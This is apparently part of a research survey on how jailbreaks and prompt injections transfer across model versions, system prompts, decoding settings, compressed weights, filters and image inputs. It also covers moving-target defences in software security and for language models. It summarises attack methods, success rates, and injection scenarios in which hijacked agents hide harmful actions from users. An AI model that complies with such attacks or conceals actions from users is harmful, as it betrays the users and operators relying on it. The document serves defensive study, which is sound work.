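*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods with 60 harmful questions on four Llama models and eight GPT models. Newer models were harder to jailbreak overall, and the trend was clearest within each family. An attack counted as successful only if the response fully answered the original question. A small model trained to judge this agreed with human labels on 95% of 330 difficult cases. By this standard, several methods had much lower success rates than the papers that introduced them reported. Those methods rewrite or split up a request, which can change its meaning so much that the model agrees to help with something else.

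A newer model is not always safer against a given attack. Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes resisted attacks better than large ones because they couldn't follow complicated instructions, which may also be why encoded requests transferred so poorly. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks that encode or transform a request start to work once a model is capable enough to follow them, unless its safety training covered that kind of transformation. An attack that failed on one release may therefore work on its more capable successor, so testers should also rerun attacks that failed on earlier releases.

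When an old attack stops working, the developer may have patched that particular attack or made the model harder to break in general. The results for Llama and GPT don't show which happened, because developers of the newest models may have trained them on attack methods that were already public. *PatchBench* (2026) is a benchmark for narrow patches. It collects prompts that have already drawn harmful answers from a particular model and makes each one a target for a patch. A patch can fix such a prompt without protecting the model against a different attack on the same request. A developer could distinguish a patch from general resistance by comparing the old and new releases on attacks that weren't used in training either one.

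A prompt-injection competition made a similar comparison. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by Gray Swan AI, the company behind the 2025 competition. The organisers took 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran each attack once on each of the 13 models in the contest. They also ran the attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

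Some of those attacks were developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes the older model look worse. But with 41 scenarios, at most 369 of them could have come from it. Even if all 369 worked on it again, at least 36% of the remaining attacks also worked, compared with at most 19% on Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model therefore also resisted more of the attacks developed on other companies' models, which suggests that its improvement goes beyond patching its predecessor's known failures. However, participants had made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison does not show how Gemini 3 Pro would have fared against people attacking it directly.

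### System prompts

Changing the system prompt can alter an attack's success rate as much as changing the model, even though the weights stay the same. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated jailbreaks against seven open models with their default prompts, then replayed the same jailbreaks with five other system prompts. Each of the five described a personality trait, such as conscientiousness or extraversion, and none mentioned safety.

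One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% of requests to 58% under the conscientiousness prompt. Another attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%. The trait alone did not determine the effect, since the conscientiousness prompt raised the success rate of one of the other two attacks on Llama 2 7B by 4 points and did not change the other's. Harmful requests without a jailbreak failed under every prompt, so testing only those requests would have shown no difference between the prompts.

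In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality prompt gave a higher success rate than the default. This is about what chance would produce, so it does not show that default prompts are unusually safe. If the default were no different from the other five prompts, it would have the highest rate about one time in six, and some other prompt would beat it in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The result is still informative because the jailbreaks were developed against the default prompt, and one might have expected them to work best there.

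Personality prompts are artificial, so Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts that users had shared. The attack succeeded on 14% of requests under the default prompt, and the role prompts changed that rate by −10 to +50 percentage points. The researchers link these shifts to the refusal direction described earlier. System prompts move a model's activations along a similar direction, and a prompt's position along it strongly predicts whether the jailbreak works. All seven models are fairly small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current commercial models.

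In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injections on a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as an agent with access to simulated bank accounts and inboxes. They report no successes under the default system prompt, but the agent often delayed payments whose details were unclear. They therefore gave it a prompt saying that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. With that prompt, 98% of banking tasks had at least one successful attack from their strongest collection. The two results may come from different attacks, so comparing them does not precisely measure the prompt's effect. But an operator who wants an agent to stop asking questions might well write a similar prompt, and some of the apparent resistance would then disappear.

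### Decoding settings

The effect of temperature depends on the attack. As the experiments on Llama 2 showed, a higher temperature can give many requests a small chance of success without raising the average success rate. *Strong but Brittle* (2025), which attacked safeguards based on a model's reasoning, found only marginal changes between temperatures of 0 and 1.6. An attack that already works nearly every time has little room to improve, but a few unusual tokens may help a lot when an attack narrowly fails. Monteuuis and colleagues complain that most papers neither fix the temperature nor report it, which makes it hard to tell whether an attack failed to transfer or was just tested at a different temperature.

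Settings also determine which tokens a model can generate. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If a refusal word has a 95% probability of being the next token, top-p sampling with $p=0.9$ keeps only that word, while top-k sampling with $k=10$ also keeps nine less likely tokens, any of which might begin a harmful answer.

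In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025), a time-limited search for harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B succeeded more than 90% of the time under top-k sampling for every $k$ tried, and noticeably less often under top-p. These rates describe what a search can find among the responses that a setting permits. An ordinary user's chance of getting a harmful response in one try may be much lower.

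An operator could also stop the temperature from affecting the decision to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes generating the start of the most likely response first. If that start is a refusal, the system returns the refusal. Otherwise, it samples a new response at the usual temperature. This would stop a misuser from getting past a refusal by repeating a request until an unlikely response came up, though it would not stop a jailbreak that makes compliance the most likely response.

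### Compressed weights

Providers often compress models by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. This makes a model cheaper to run but slightly changes its calculations. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) gave 300 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to several versions of Qwen3-4B. The full model complied with 44, an 8-bit version with 40, a 4-bit version with 57, and a version compressed with another method, AWQ, with 33. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

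Compression appeared to damage the smaller Qwen3-1.7B more, with compliance rising from 57% in the full model to 78% in the 4-bit version. But 42% of the 4-bit model's responses were so repetitive that the researchers classed them as incoherent, compared with 3% for the full model. Some of the responses counted as compliant may therefore be neither refusals nor helpful answers.

They also searched for a suffix that would jailbreak the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B while the full model still refused. They developed it on 24 requests and tested it on 426 others. When they counted any response without a refusal phrase as compliance, the 4-bit model's compliance appeared to rise from 46% to 80%. A language-model judge found that it rose only from 44% to 46%, or nine more requests, because most of the new answers began agreeably but contained nothing harmful. On the full model, the suffix reduced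 compliance from 36% to 33%. An attack can therefore affect the two versions differently, but this one barely made the 4-bit model more dangerous.

None of these tests checks whether prompts that jailbroke the full model also work on the compressed version, which is what a provider would most want to know. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) comes closest, but its attack alters a model's weights instead of the prompt. After the attack, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 85% of harmful requests. Compressing the altered model to 8 bits made almost no difference, while compressing it to 4 bits cut the rate to 40%. This result may not apply to ordinary jailbreaks, because rounding can erase small changes to weights and a jailbreak prompt does not depend on such changes.

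### Filters and routers

A filter can block an old attack without making the model it protects any more resistant. Zhang and colleagues replayed three prompt-injection templates, found by an automated search, on three models with three filters. With no filter, at least one template worked on 71% to 88% of tasks. PromptLocate, which tries to find and delete injected text, made almost no difference. DataSentinel, which blocks suspicious inputs, reduced success to between 59% and 70%. DataFilter, which rewrites documents to remove injections, reduced it to between 13% and 32%, but the agents also answered fewer of the users' own questions correctly. The researchers did not adapt the templates to the filters, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

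Filters also become less effective as attackers adopt new methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted on which ones worked, and they used the votes to simulate how each jailbreak spread. They trained a filter on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The attackers in this dataset were not trying to evade that filter, so ordinary changes in popular jailbreaks were enough to weaken it.

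Because most of the change was gradual, weekly retraining kept up with it. The filter labelled new requests itself and trained on those labels, with no further human help. This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with one ordinary request in 1,000 wrongly flagged. Retraining worked less well on completely new kinds of attack, since a filter that mislabels them then trains on its own errors. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second check that separates the suspected jailbreak from its harmful request, attaches it to other harmful requests and tests whether a model answers them. This check missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained filter but caught some machine-generated ones that the filter missed. The data is evidence that filters go out of date, but it is from 2023, so the rate may be different now.

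There is no comparable measurement for routers, which choose a model for each request, or for fallbacks, which pass a request to another model when the main one is unavailable or declines it. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time on the main model and 50% of the time on a weaker one. If a tenth of requests go to the weaker model regardless of their content, the overall success rate is 9.5%, nearly twice that of the main model. Most real routers probably consider the content, in which case a jailbreak's wording affects both which model receives it and whether that model complies. Testing each model separately would miss the effect on routing.

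### Different tasks and tools

The competition that included Gemini 2.5 Pro is the largest source of evidence on how well prompt injections work across different tasks. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The agent used tools such as email or home automation in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in 8. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and also gave the user a final reply that hid it. For example, an agent might mark an urgent email as read and then leave it out of a summary of the inbox.

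Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conditions favoured the attacker. Participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers usually would not. Providers also switched off their filters at the organisers' request, so the rates are for the models without filters.

Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time in tool scenarios, 3.1% in computer-use scenarios and 2.5% in coding scenarios, but not every model followed this order. Gemini 2.5 Pro was hijacked more often when it operated a computer (16.2%) than when it used tools (8.9%), as was Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% against 0.6%). A provider's earlier results may therefore not hold once it gives an agent control of a screen. But these figures don't isolate the effect of the tools, because the tasks and the text around the injection also differed.

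The strategies that worked best also depended on the setting. Dziemian and colleagues listed the top three for each of the three settings, and only one strategy appeared on more than one list. Yet some templates worked across many scenarios and models with small changes. The largest group contained 63 very similar attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. Together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

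All 63 came from one participant, who could adjust the wording each time. They show that a person can quickly adapt one idea to many tasks, but not that the same text would work in 21 places. The difference matters for a hijacker, who can rewrite the attack slightly for each kind of agent but may not know enough about a particular victim to tailor it further.

Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may inflate apparent transfer. Replaying the attacks does not remove this problem. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but as with o3 in the 2025 competition, participants may have developed some of them on weaker models first. Chance failures, however, lower the measured transfer, because each replay was a single attempt and many attacks failed even when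 replayed on the model they had originally beaten.

### Text attacks replayed as images

A deployment can also change the form in which the model receives the same material. Zhang and colleagues converted every document or tool result that an attacker might control into an image of its text, and left the user's instructions as text. Models learn to follow instructions mostly from text examples, so the researchers expected them to read the images but be less likely to follow instructions in them. Across ten models and seven fixed attack templates, the conversion never increased the attack success rate and usually lowered it. On one test, the success rate against GPT-5.4 mini fell from 75% to zero. Presenting the material as speech had a similar effect on two audio models, lowering the success rate from 27% to 1% on one and from 51% to 16% on the other.

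The researchers then compared old attacks with adapted ones. They trained a small model to write suffixes for injections sent as text, replayed those injections as images, and separately trained it to write suffixes for images. The success rates on banking and office tasks were:

| Target model | Sent as text | Text attack replayed as an image | Attack adapted to images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 97.8% | 14.4% | 30.0% |
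| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.8% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 22.2% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

On GPT-5.4 mini, attacks adapted for images succeeded 11 times as often as text attacks replayed as images, though still less than half as often as attacks sent as text. Testing only the replayed attacks would wrongly suggest that the model is almost immune to attacks sent as images. In a separate test with documents supplied by the user, adaptation raised the success rate on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 14% to 56%, while the other three models stayed at or below about 3% with or without adaptation.

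Adapted attacks did not always do better than replayed ones. In a second search method, a language model wrote whole templates. Text attacks found this way worked on GPT-5.4 mini 21% of the time when replayed as images, but when the same method searched for image attacks directly, the success rate was only 4%. A search with a limited budget can miss the best attack, so a careful tester needs to run both the old attacks and the adapted ones.

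Zhang and colleagues did this for six models on 45 combinations of a banking task and an attacker's goal. They pooled the attacks from both search methods with those that seven experts had found in 144 hours, and counted a combination as compromised if any attack in the pool succeeded. Delivering the attacks as images reduced the share of combinations compromised from 98% to 10% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83% to 31% on GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 98% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

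The results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 show most clearly that a model that resists a fixed set of old attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. In the main agent test, none of the seven fixed templates worked on either model when presented as an image, but the pool compromised 12% of the banking combinations on Opus 4.7 and 17% on GPT-5.5. The gap is partly due to more attempts, since the pool contained hundreds of attacks, and the tasks were not identical.

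The protection is also specific to prompt injection. For jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answered harmful requests posed as images after refusing them as text. Further training can weaken the protection. When the researchers fine-tuned three open models on harmless instructions shown as images, injections delivered as images became 13 to 19 percentage points more successful. If a provider trains its next model to follow instructions on a screen, image attacks that had failed could therefore start working, even with no other change to the deployment.

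## Moving-target defence in computer security

The changes described so far were part of running a product, such as compressing a model to save money, and were not meant to break old attacks. In moving-target defence, an operator deliberately varies a system so that what an attacker learns about one copy, or at one time, is less useful against another copy or at a later time. Some researchers reserve the name for systems that keep changing and call fixed differences between copies "diversity". Both ideas come from work on conventional software, where researchers can say fairly precisely which attackers each one stops.

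### Identical copies share their flaws

Software companies distribute huge numbers of identical copies of a program. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) acknowledged that identical copies behave consistently and are easier to debug, distribute and maintain. But once an attacker finds a way into one computer, every computer with the same configuration is open to the same attack. They argued that if attackers had to tailor each attack to a particular machine, only machines holding valuable information would be worth the trouble, and their owners could protect those with stronger methods.

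The attacker can also do most of the work in private. Larsen, Homescu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Automated Software Diversity* that anyone can download a copy of a popular program, look for a flaw in it at leisure, and then use the flaw against everyone who runs that program. A transfer attack developed on an open language model works in much the same way, except that the open model only resembles the target.

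A monoculture is a population of identical systems, a term borrowed from farming. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied it to Microsoft's dominance of operating systems. *Monopolies and security*, a notice of the report on the news site LWN.net, summarises its claim as "When one system is vulnerable, all systems are vulnerable." The report proposed remedies to increase competition, such as forcing Microsoft to make Office available for other operating systems.

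Forrest and colleagues had proposed automatically making copies of one program differ, a remedy that does not need competing vendors. Many details of a compiled program are arbitrary, such as where it keeps each piece of data in memory. Many attacks depend on these details, though legitimate use doesn't. In a buffer overflow, for example, the attacker sends more input than a program has set aside room for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including the address of the instruction the program will run next. To overwrite that address, the attacker has to know how far away it is, and the distance is the same in all identical copies.

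Forrest and colleagues tested the idea by changing a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of random padding to blocks of memory that an attacker might overflow. A published attack on a Linux printing program then stopped working. The padding barely changed the running time of two test programs, and they estimated that it increased use of the affected memory area by 10% to 15%. Each padding had only eight possible sizes, so an attacker who could retry might still have succeeded.

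### Guessing a memory layout

The most widely used defence of this kind is address-space layout randomisation. A program's memory has separate areas for its own code, for shared libraries of common functions and for temporary data. An attacker who controls what a program runs next usually wants it to run a useful piece of code, and needs that code's address. Randomisation adds a random offset to the starting address of each area when the program starts, so the address differs from machine to machine. The PaX project built the first version for Linux in 2000, and Microsoft followed with Windows Vista. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer felt "total vindication" at the direction Microsoft was taking.

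The protection depends on how many layouts are possible. On the 32-bit computers of the time, an address had 32 binary digits, or bits. PaX could not easily change the last 12, which give a position within a block of memory. It also left the first 4 alone so that programs could still reserve large stretches of memory. That left 16 random bits for the area containing the shared libraries, or $2^{16}=65{,}536$ layouts.

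Suppose there are $N$ equally likely layouts and each guess tests one of them. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can cross off every wrong guess. The right layout is equally likely to be first, second or last on the attacker's list, so the expected number of guesses is the average of the numbers from 1 to $N$:

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+N}{N}=\frac{N+1}{2}$$

If the system draws a new layout after every failed guess, crossing off wrong guesses is useless, because each new guess has a $1/N$ chance whatever came before. Let $E$ be the expected number of guesses. The attacker always makes one guess, and with probability $1-1/N$ is then back at the start:

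$$E=1+\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)E,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E=N$$

With 16 random bits, an attacker needs about 32,769 guesses on average to find a fixed layout and 65,536 to find one that changes after every guess. Changing the layout therefore at most doubles the work, which is no more than adding one random bit to a fixed layout would do. After 65,536 guesses, the attacker is certain to have found a fixed layout but still has a 37% chance of not having found one that keeps changing.

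Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, measured how long it takes to guess a randomized memory layout. They attacked an Apache web server protected by PaX, after adding a flaw similar to one previously found in a real Apache module. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the connection, and Apache started a new one with the same layout. A correct guess made the connection hang, so the attacker could recognise it. The attack took an average of 216 seconds over ten trials, ranging from 29 to 810.

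This works out at roughly 150 guesses a second. At that speed, redrawing the layout after each failed guess would raise the average attack time to about seven minutes. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to have at least 40 bits available for randomisation, which would raise the average to more than a century even with a fixed layout. They concluded that designers should add randomness instead of redrawing more often.

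Randomisation protects much better against an attacker who gets only one try at each victim. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Address Space Layout Randomization* give the example of the Slammer worm, which infected 75,000 database servers using the same code on every machine. If each server had used one of 65,536 layouts at random (16 bits of randomness), and the worm had made a single fixed guess, it would have infected about one of them. Sixteen bits delay a persistent attacker by only a few minutes, though. Real worms can retry, and Shacham and colleagues thought that in practice 16 bits would only slow their spread a little.

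Large websites spread incoming requests over many servers, so an attacker does not know which server, with which layout, will answer the next request. According to Shacham and colleagues, this slows the attack only by a factor of two, since each guess still has a $1/N$ chance of succeeding. It also helps the attacker hide, because no single server records all the crashes.

The other defence is to count crashes and react when there are too many. If the alarm goes off at ten crashes a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and succeed in about two and a half days on average. Shutting the server down at the first crash would stop the guessing, but anyone could take the site offline with a single request that crashes it.

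### Attacks that avoid the guessing

The calculation above assumes that the attack depends on the layout, that each guess covers one layout, and that the attacker can find the right layout only by guessing. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) examine the kinds of attack for which these assumptions fail, and argue that changing the target is often much less helpful than one would expect.

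A moving-target defence does not stop attacks that don't depend on the property it varies. For example, an attack that inserts database commands through a web form works wherever the program sits in memory. The defence also doesn't protect anything its designers left out of the randomisation. Mac OS X Snow Leopard moved the shared libraries but left the program's own code and data at fixed addresses, which attackers could use instead. Changing the layout more often does not help against either kind of attack.

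In other cases, one guess covers many layouts. An attacker can put a run of do-nothing instructions in front of the harmful code, so that a jump to any point in the run leads to that code. A run of 127 bytes can remove up to 7 bits of randomness. Some attacks on web browsers filled much of the memory with such runs and often succeeded on the first attempt. The number of layouts is therefore only an upper limit on the protection. If each guess works on $w$ layouts, and the attacker can choose guesses that don't overlap, the number of guesses needed to cover all $N$ layouts falls from $N$ to about $N/w$.

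Larsen, Homescu and colleagues raise the same objection to measuring security by the number of possible variants, because two variants can differ in many details and still be vulnerable to the same attack. They found no studies of how widely a method's variants are spread across the range of possible variants.

An attacker may also be able to find out the layout instead of guessing it. Simple randomisation moves a whole library by one offset, so a single leaked address reveals the position of everything in it. Researchers responded by shuffling smaller pieces of code separately, but others defeated some of those schemes too. One attack read the program's code from memory as it ran and assembled an exploit to match. Another obtained the information it needed by observing whether the server crashed. Larsen, Homescu and colleagues note that every security evaluation they surveyed assumed that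 the attacker could not see the effects of the diversification, and leaks like these undermine that assumption.

Changing the layout after a leak can make the stolen information useless, but only if the change happens before the attacker uses it. Evans and colleagues point out that attackers can automate the step from leak to exploit, so the defender may have only the time of two network round trips. Changing the layout that often is impractical for most services.

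Frequent changes help most when the attacker has to collect the secret piece by piece. Evans and colleagues take the example of a four-byte key. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are about 4.3 billion keys. An attacker who can confirm one byte at a time, however, needs at most $4\times256=1{,}024$ guesses, and 514 on average. Suppose the defender now replaces the key after every $m$ guesses. The attacker has to find all four bytes within one run of $m$, and for values of $m$ up to 256 the chance of that is

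$$P(m)=\binom{m}{4}\Big/\,256^4$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of keys that an attacker would find within $m$ guesses by trying the values of each byte in order. For $m=100$, the chance of finding the key is about 0.09% per run, so the attack takes about 110,000 guesses on average. For $m=25$, it takes about 8.5 million. At 150 guesses a second, the attacks take about 12 minutes and 16 hours respectively. Changing keys helps far more here than against plain guessing, where it gains a factor of two, but the benefit depends heavily on how often the keys change. Evans and colleagues regard a change every 50 or 100 guesses as too slow to be effective. They report that one of their systems could replace such keys every 100 milliseconds while running 14% slower on average.

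A defender can also combine several kinds of randomisation. Suppose one defence has 24 bits of randomness and a second has 8. If the attacker has to guess both correctly at once, there are $2^{32}$ combinations to search. If the attacker can test each separately, there are only $2^{24}+2^{8}$ possibilities, so the second defence adds almost nothing.

### Running several variants side by side

All the defences so far rely on keeping the current layout secret, but the one proposed in *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) does not. It sends every input to two or more variants of a program and compares how they behave. The variants behave identically on normal inputs but differently under a certain kind of attack, so a difference is a sign of an attack. When the system detects a difference, it holds back the output and restarts the variants.

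In the simplest example, one variant uses only memory addresses that begin with 0 and the other uses only addresses that begin with 1. Any particular address that an attack relies on is therefore invalid in one of the variants, and the operating system detects the invalid access. This holds even if the attacker knows exactly how both variants work.

This guarantee requires that the variants stay in equivalent states on normal inputs, and that any input that compromises one variant triggers an alarm in another. The first requirement proved difficult even for a web server. The first prototype ran the variants on separate machines, and a page that included the time or the machine's address could differ between them without an attack. The average response time also rose from 0.2 to 2.9 milliseconds. Cox and colleagues then moved the comparison into the operating system, where both variants could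 receive the same data from the same calls, though small differences in timing remained. Software with random outputs, such as a language model that samples its responses, would constantly set off such an alarm unless the comparison ignored harmless differences.

The second requirement limits the defence to attacks that the designers had in mind. The defence in the address example does not stop an attack that uses only relative positions in memory, because these are the same in both variants. Techniques that are safe on their own can also be vulnerable when combined in a system of this kind, and *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity* (Davis, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) gives examples.

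Other projects compared programs from different companies, such as the web servers Apache and Microsoft's IIS. This can catch attacks on an application's logic, which shuffling memory cannot. But the two programs give slightly different answers to ordinary requests, so someone has to decide how large a difference counts as suspicious. Independently written programs can also share flaws. Cox and colleagues cite experiments in which separate teams working from the same specification made some of the same mistakes.

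### What variation costs and how researchers test it

In their survey, Larsen, Homescu and colleagues collected figures on the slowdown each method causes, nearly all from the method's own developers. Methods that vary a program before it reaches the user generally slow it down by 1% to 11%, compared with typically 1% to 250% for methods applied on the user's own computer. They cite an estimate that a security measure must keep the slowdown below 5% to 10% to be widely adopted. Of the randomising defences they covered, only address-space randomisation had reached wide use. It slowed a set of standard test programs by 9% on 32-bit computers and 2% on 64-bit ones.

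These figures leave out the cost of making and maintaining the variants. A company that compiles a separate variant for each customer multiplies its computing bill by the number of customers, although reusing repeated steps can cut compilation time by up to 92%. It also has to store and deliver a different file for each customer.

Diversity also makes software harder to maintain. Developers normally match crash reports from different users to find the most common faults, but the same fault can produce different reports in different variants. If the files differ, each one may need its own patch. Uniformity helps attackers, but it also lets a developer find a fault once and fix it everywhere. Forrest and colleagues conceded that diversity would complicate testing, but they also thought a program that kept working under random variation would be more trustworthy than one tested in a single form.

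Measuring the security gained is harder than measuring the slowdown. Most studies in the survey calculated the number of possible variants, argued that the attack could not work, or showed that a known attack stopped working after randomisation. Like replaying old jailbreaks on an updated model, this last test doesn't show how hard it would be to adapt the attack. A few studies used a stricter test, looking for useful pieces of code that keep the same position and function in several variants, because an attacker could use those pieces to build one exploit that works on all those variants.

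Later research tried to measure the benefits and drawbacks of these defences together. *Automated Effectiveness Evaluation of Moving Target Defenses* (Taylor, Zaffarano and colleagues, 2016) used separate metrics for the effects on attacks and on the system's normal work. Pham, Philip and colleagues (2018) tested two defences together against a multi-step attack and checked whether the service stayed available. They still described measuring such defences as a mostly open problem.

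More change does not always make a system more secure, even if the change adds no overhead. In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell built two mathematical models in which some settings leave the system less secure than before. This could happen, for example, if some states are weaker than others, since a system that keeps changing will eventually enter its weakest state while a patient attacker is still trying to break in.

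### Conditions for success

The first four conditions below follow from the analysis by Evans and colleagues and the survey by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues. The fifth is a design rule that Forrest and colleagues set out in 1997. A system that compares variants side by side doesn't need secrecy or frequent changes, but its variants must not all be vulnerable to the same input.

| Condition | What happens otherwise | Example |
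|---|---|---|
| The variation affects something the attack depends on | The same attack works on every variant | Database commands in a web form work under any memory layout |
| There are many states, and a single attack works on few of them | The attacker succeeds by guessing, or with one attack that covers many states | Guessing 16 random bits took 216 seconds on average |
| The attacker cannot find out the current state | The attacker tailors the attack to it | One leaked address gives away the position of a whole library |
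| The state changes before the attacker can use what they have learned | The attack finishes first | An automated exploit can follow a leak within two network round trips |
| Legitimate users get the same service at an acceptable cost | Operators do not adopt the defence, or they switch it off | Some methods slow programs by as much as 250% |

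## Serving each request with a randomly chosen configuration

Since 2023, researchers have applied moving-target defence to language models by randomly choosing the model, its settings or the form of the input for every request. A jailbreak prepared on one configuration may therefore be used against a different one. The target cannot change more often than once per request, but each retry also gives the attacker another randomly chosen configuration, and eventually one may be vulnerable.

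### Choosing an answer from several models

Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023), in *Jailbreaker in Jail*, describe what they call the first moving-target defence for language models. Their system sends each request to eight models: two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard, a model from Anthropic and four versions of Llama 2. It scores each answer as

$$\text{quality}-\alpha\times\text{toxicity}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much toxicity counts. An outside service rates the toxicity. The quality rating combines a classifier that recognises refusals with a measure of how well the answer fits the question. The system discards answers that score below a threshold and returns one of the rest at random.

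Chen and colleagues tested the system on four ready-made jailbreaks. The most successful one drew a harmful answer from three of the eight individual models, but the full system gave no harmful answers to any of the four. The full system also never refused, although up to half of the individual models did.

This improvement came from filtering the answers, not from choosing among them at random. Without the filter, a random choice among the eight answers would still have given the strongest jailbreak a three-in-eight chance of succeeding. A system that always returned the highest-scoring answer would probably have done just as well.

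Discarding refusals could help an attacker. Suppose seven models refuse a request and the eighth gives harmful instructions in polite language. If the toxicity score misses the harm, the system discards the seven refusals and returns the only answer left. An attack that works on one model in eight would then succeed every time. Four prompts are too few to show how often this would happen, and Chen and colleagues say the system needs testing on more attacks.

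The system also uses a lot of compute, since it generates eight answers to every request and shows the user only one. Even if the models run in parallel, the user has to wait for the slowest.

### Changing the settings and the system prompt

Two of the same researchers then tried an approach that uses fewer resources because it needs only one model. In *FlexLLM*, Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) draw a new temperature, top-k, top-p and response length limit for each request, and also vary the system prompt. Before deployment, they test all 3,990 combinations of their listed settings on harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and choose how often to use each combination based on the results. They also have ChatGPT reword the system prompt, and they keep the versions that do best.

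The defence's stated aim is to avoid vulnerable settings, but its published algorithm gives less weight to settings that produced refusals, which would favour the vulnerable ones. It is unclear whether the mistake is in the defence or only in the write-up.

The experiments tested four attacks on five open models of about 7 billion parameters, using attack prompts from an earlier study. On average, the defence reduced the share of attack prompts that succeeded from 33% to 15% on Dolphin (an uncensored version of Llama 2), from 9% to 3% on Vicuna, and from 3% to 1% on the chat version of Llama 2. None of the attacks worked on Guanaco or Falcon, even without the defence.

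The paper's headline claim that attack success fell from 74% to 0% is misleading. The 74% matches the success rate of one attack on Dolphin under a rival defence, and the same attack succeeded only 10% of the time with no defence. The 0% is also uncertain, because two tables list the same four success rates for the defended Dolphin but pair them with different attacks. This attack succeeded either 0% or 32% of the time, though the average across the four attacks is 15% in both tables.

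Chen and colleagues also compared choosing the decoding settings at random for each request with using one fixed setting. On four of the five models, the average attack success rates differed by less than two percentage points. On Dolphin, for example, they were 49% with random settings and 50.5% with a fixed one. Random settings did clearly better only on Falcon, where the rate was 3.5%, compared with 10.5% for a fixed setting.

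The full defence did much better than either, so most of its benefit seems to come from selecting good settings and system prompts. This would fit the finding by Park and colleagues that a system prompt alone can change an attack's success rate by tens of percentage points. The researchers did not test the selected settings and prompts while keeping them fixed, so it is unclear whether changing them at every request adds anything.

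FlexLLM adds little delay because it generates only one response per request. The researchers judged answer quality by perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Perplexity can detect garbled text but not wrong or incomplete answers. One of the length limits they list is 50 tokens, or about 40 words, which would cut many useful answers short.

### Voting over altered copies of the input

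Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, randomise the input instead of the model. They noticed that suffixes found by a search program are fragile. Changing a tenth of a suffix's characters at random could cut its success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM uses this in four steps:

1. It makes $N$ copies of the user's prompt and changes a random share $q$ of the characters in each.
2. The model responds to every copy.
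3. A judge decides whether each response is harmful.
4. If more than half are harmful, the system returns one of the harmful responses at random. Otherwise it returns one of the harmless ones.

Without a defence, the suffix attack by Zou and colleagues succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced the rate to below 1% on both models when it replaced random characters in more than six copies of each request. With two copies, the rate was 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, which rewrites the request in ordinary language. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

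The model has to respond to $N$ altered copies of each request, and Robey and colleagues typically use up to 20. The altered characters also make ordinary questions harder to understand. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% on Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% on Vicuna.

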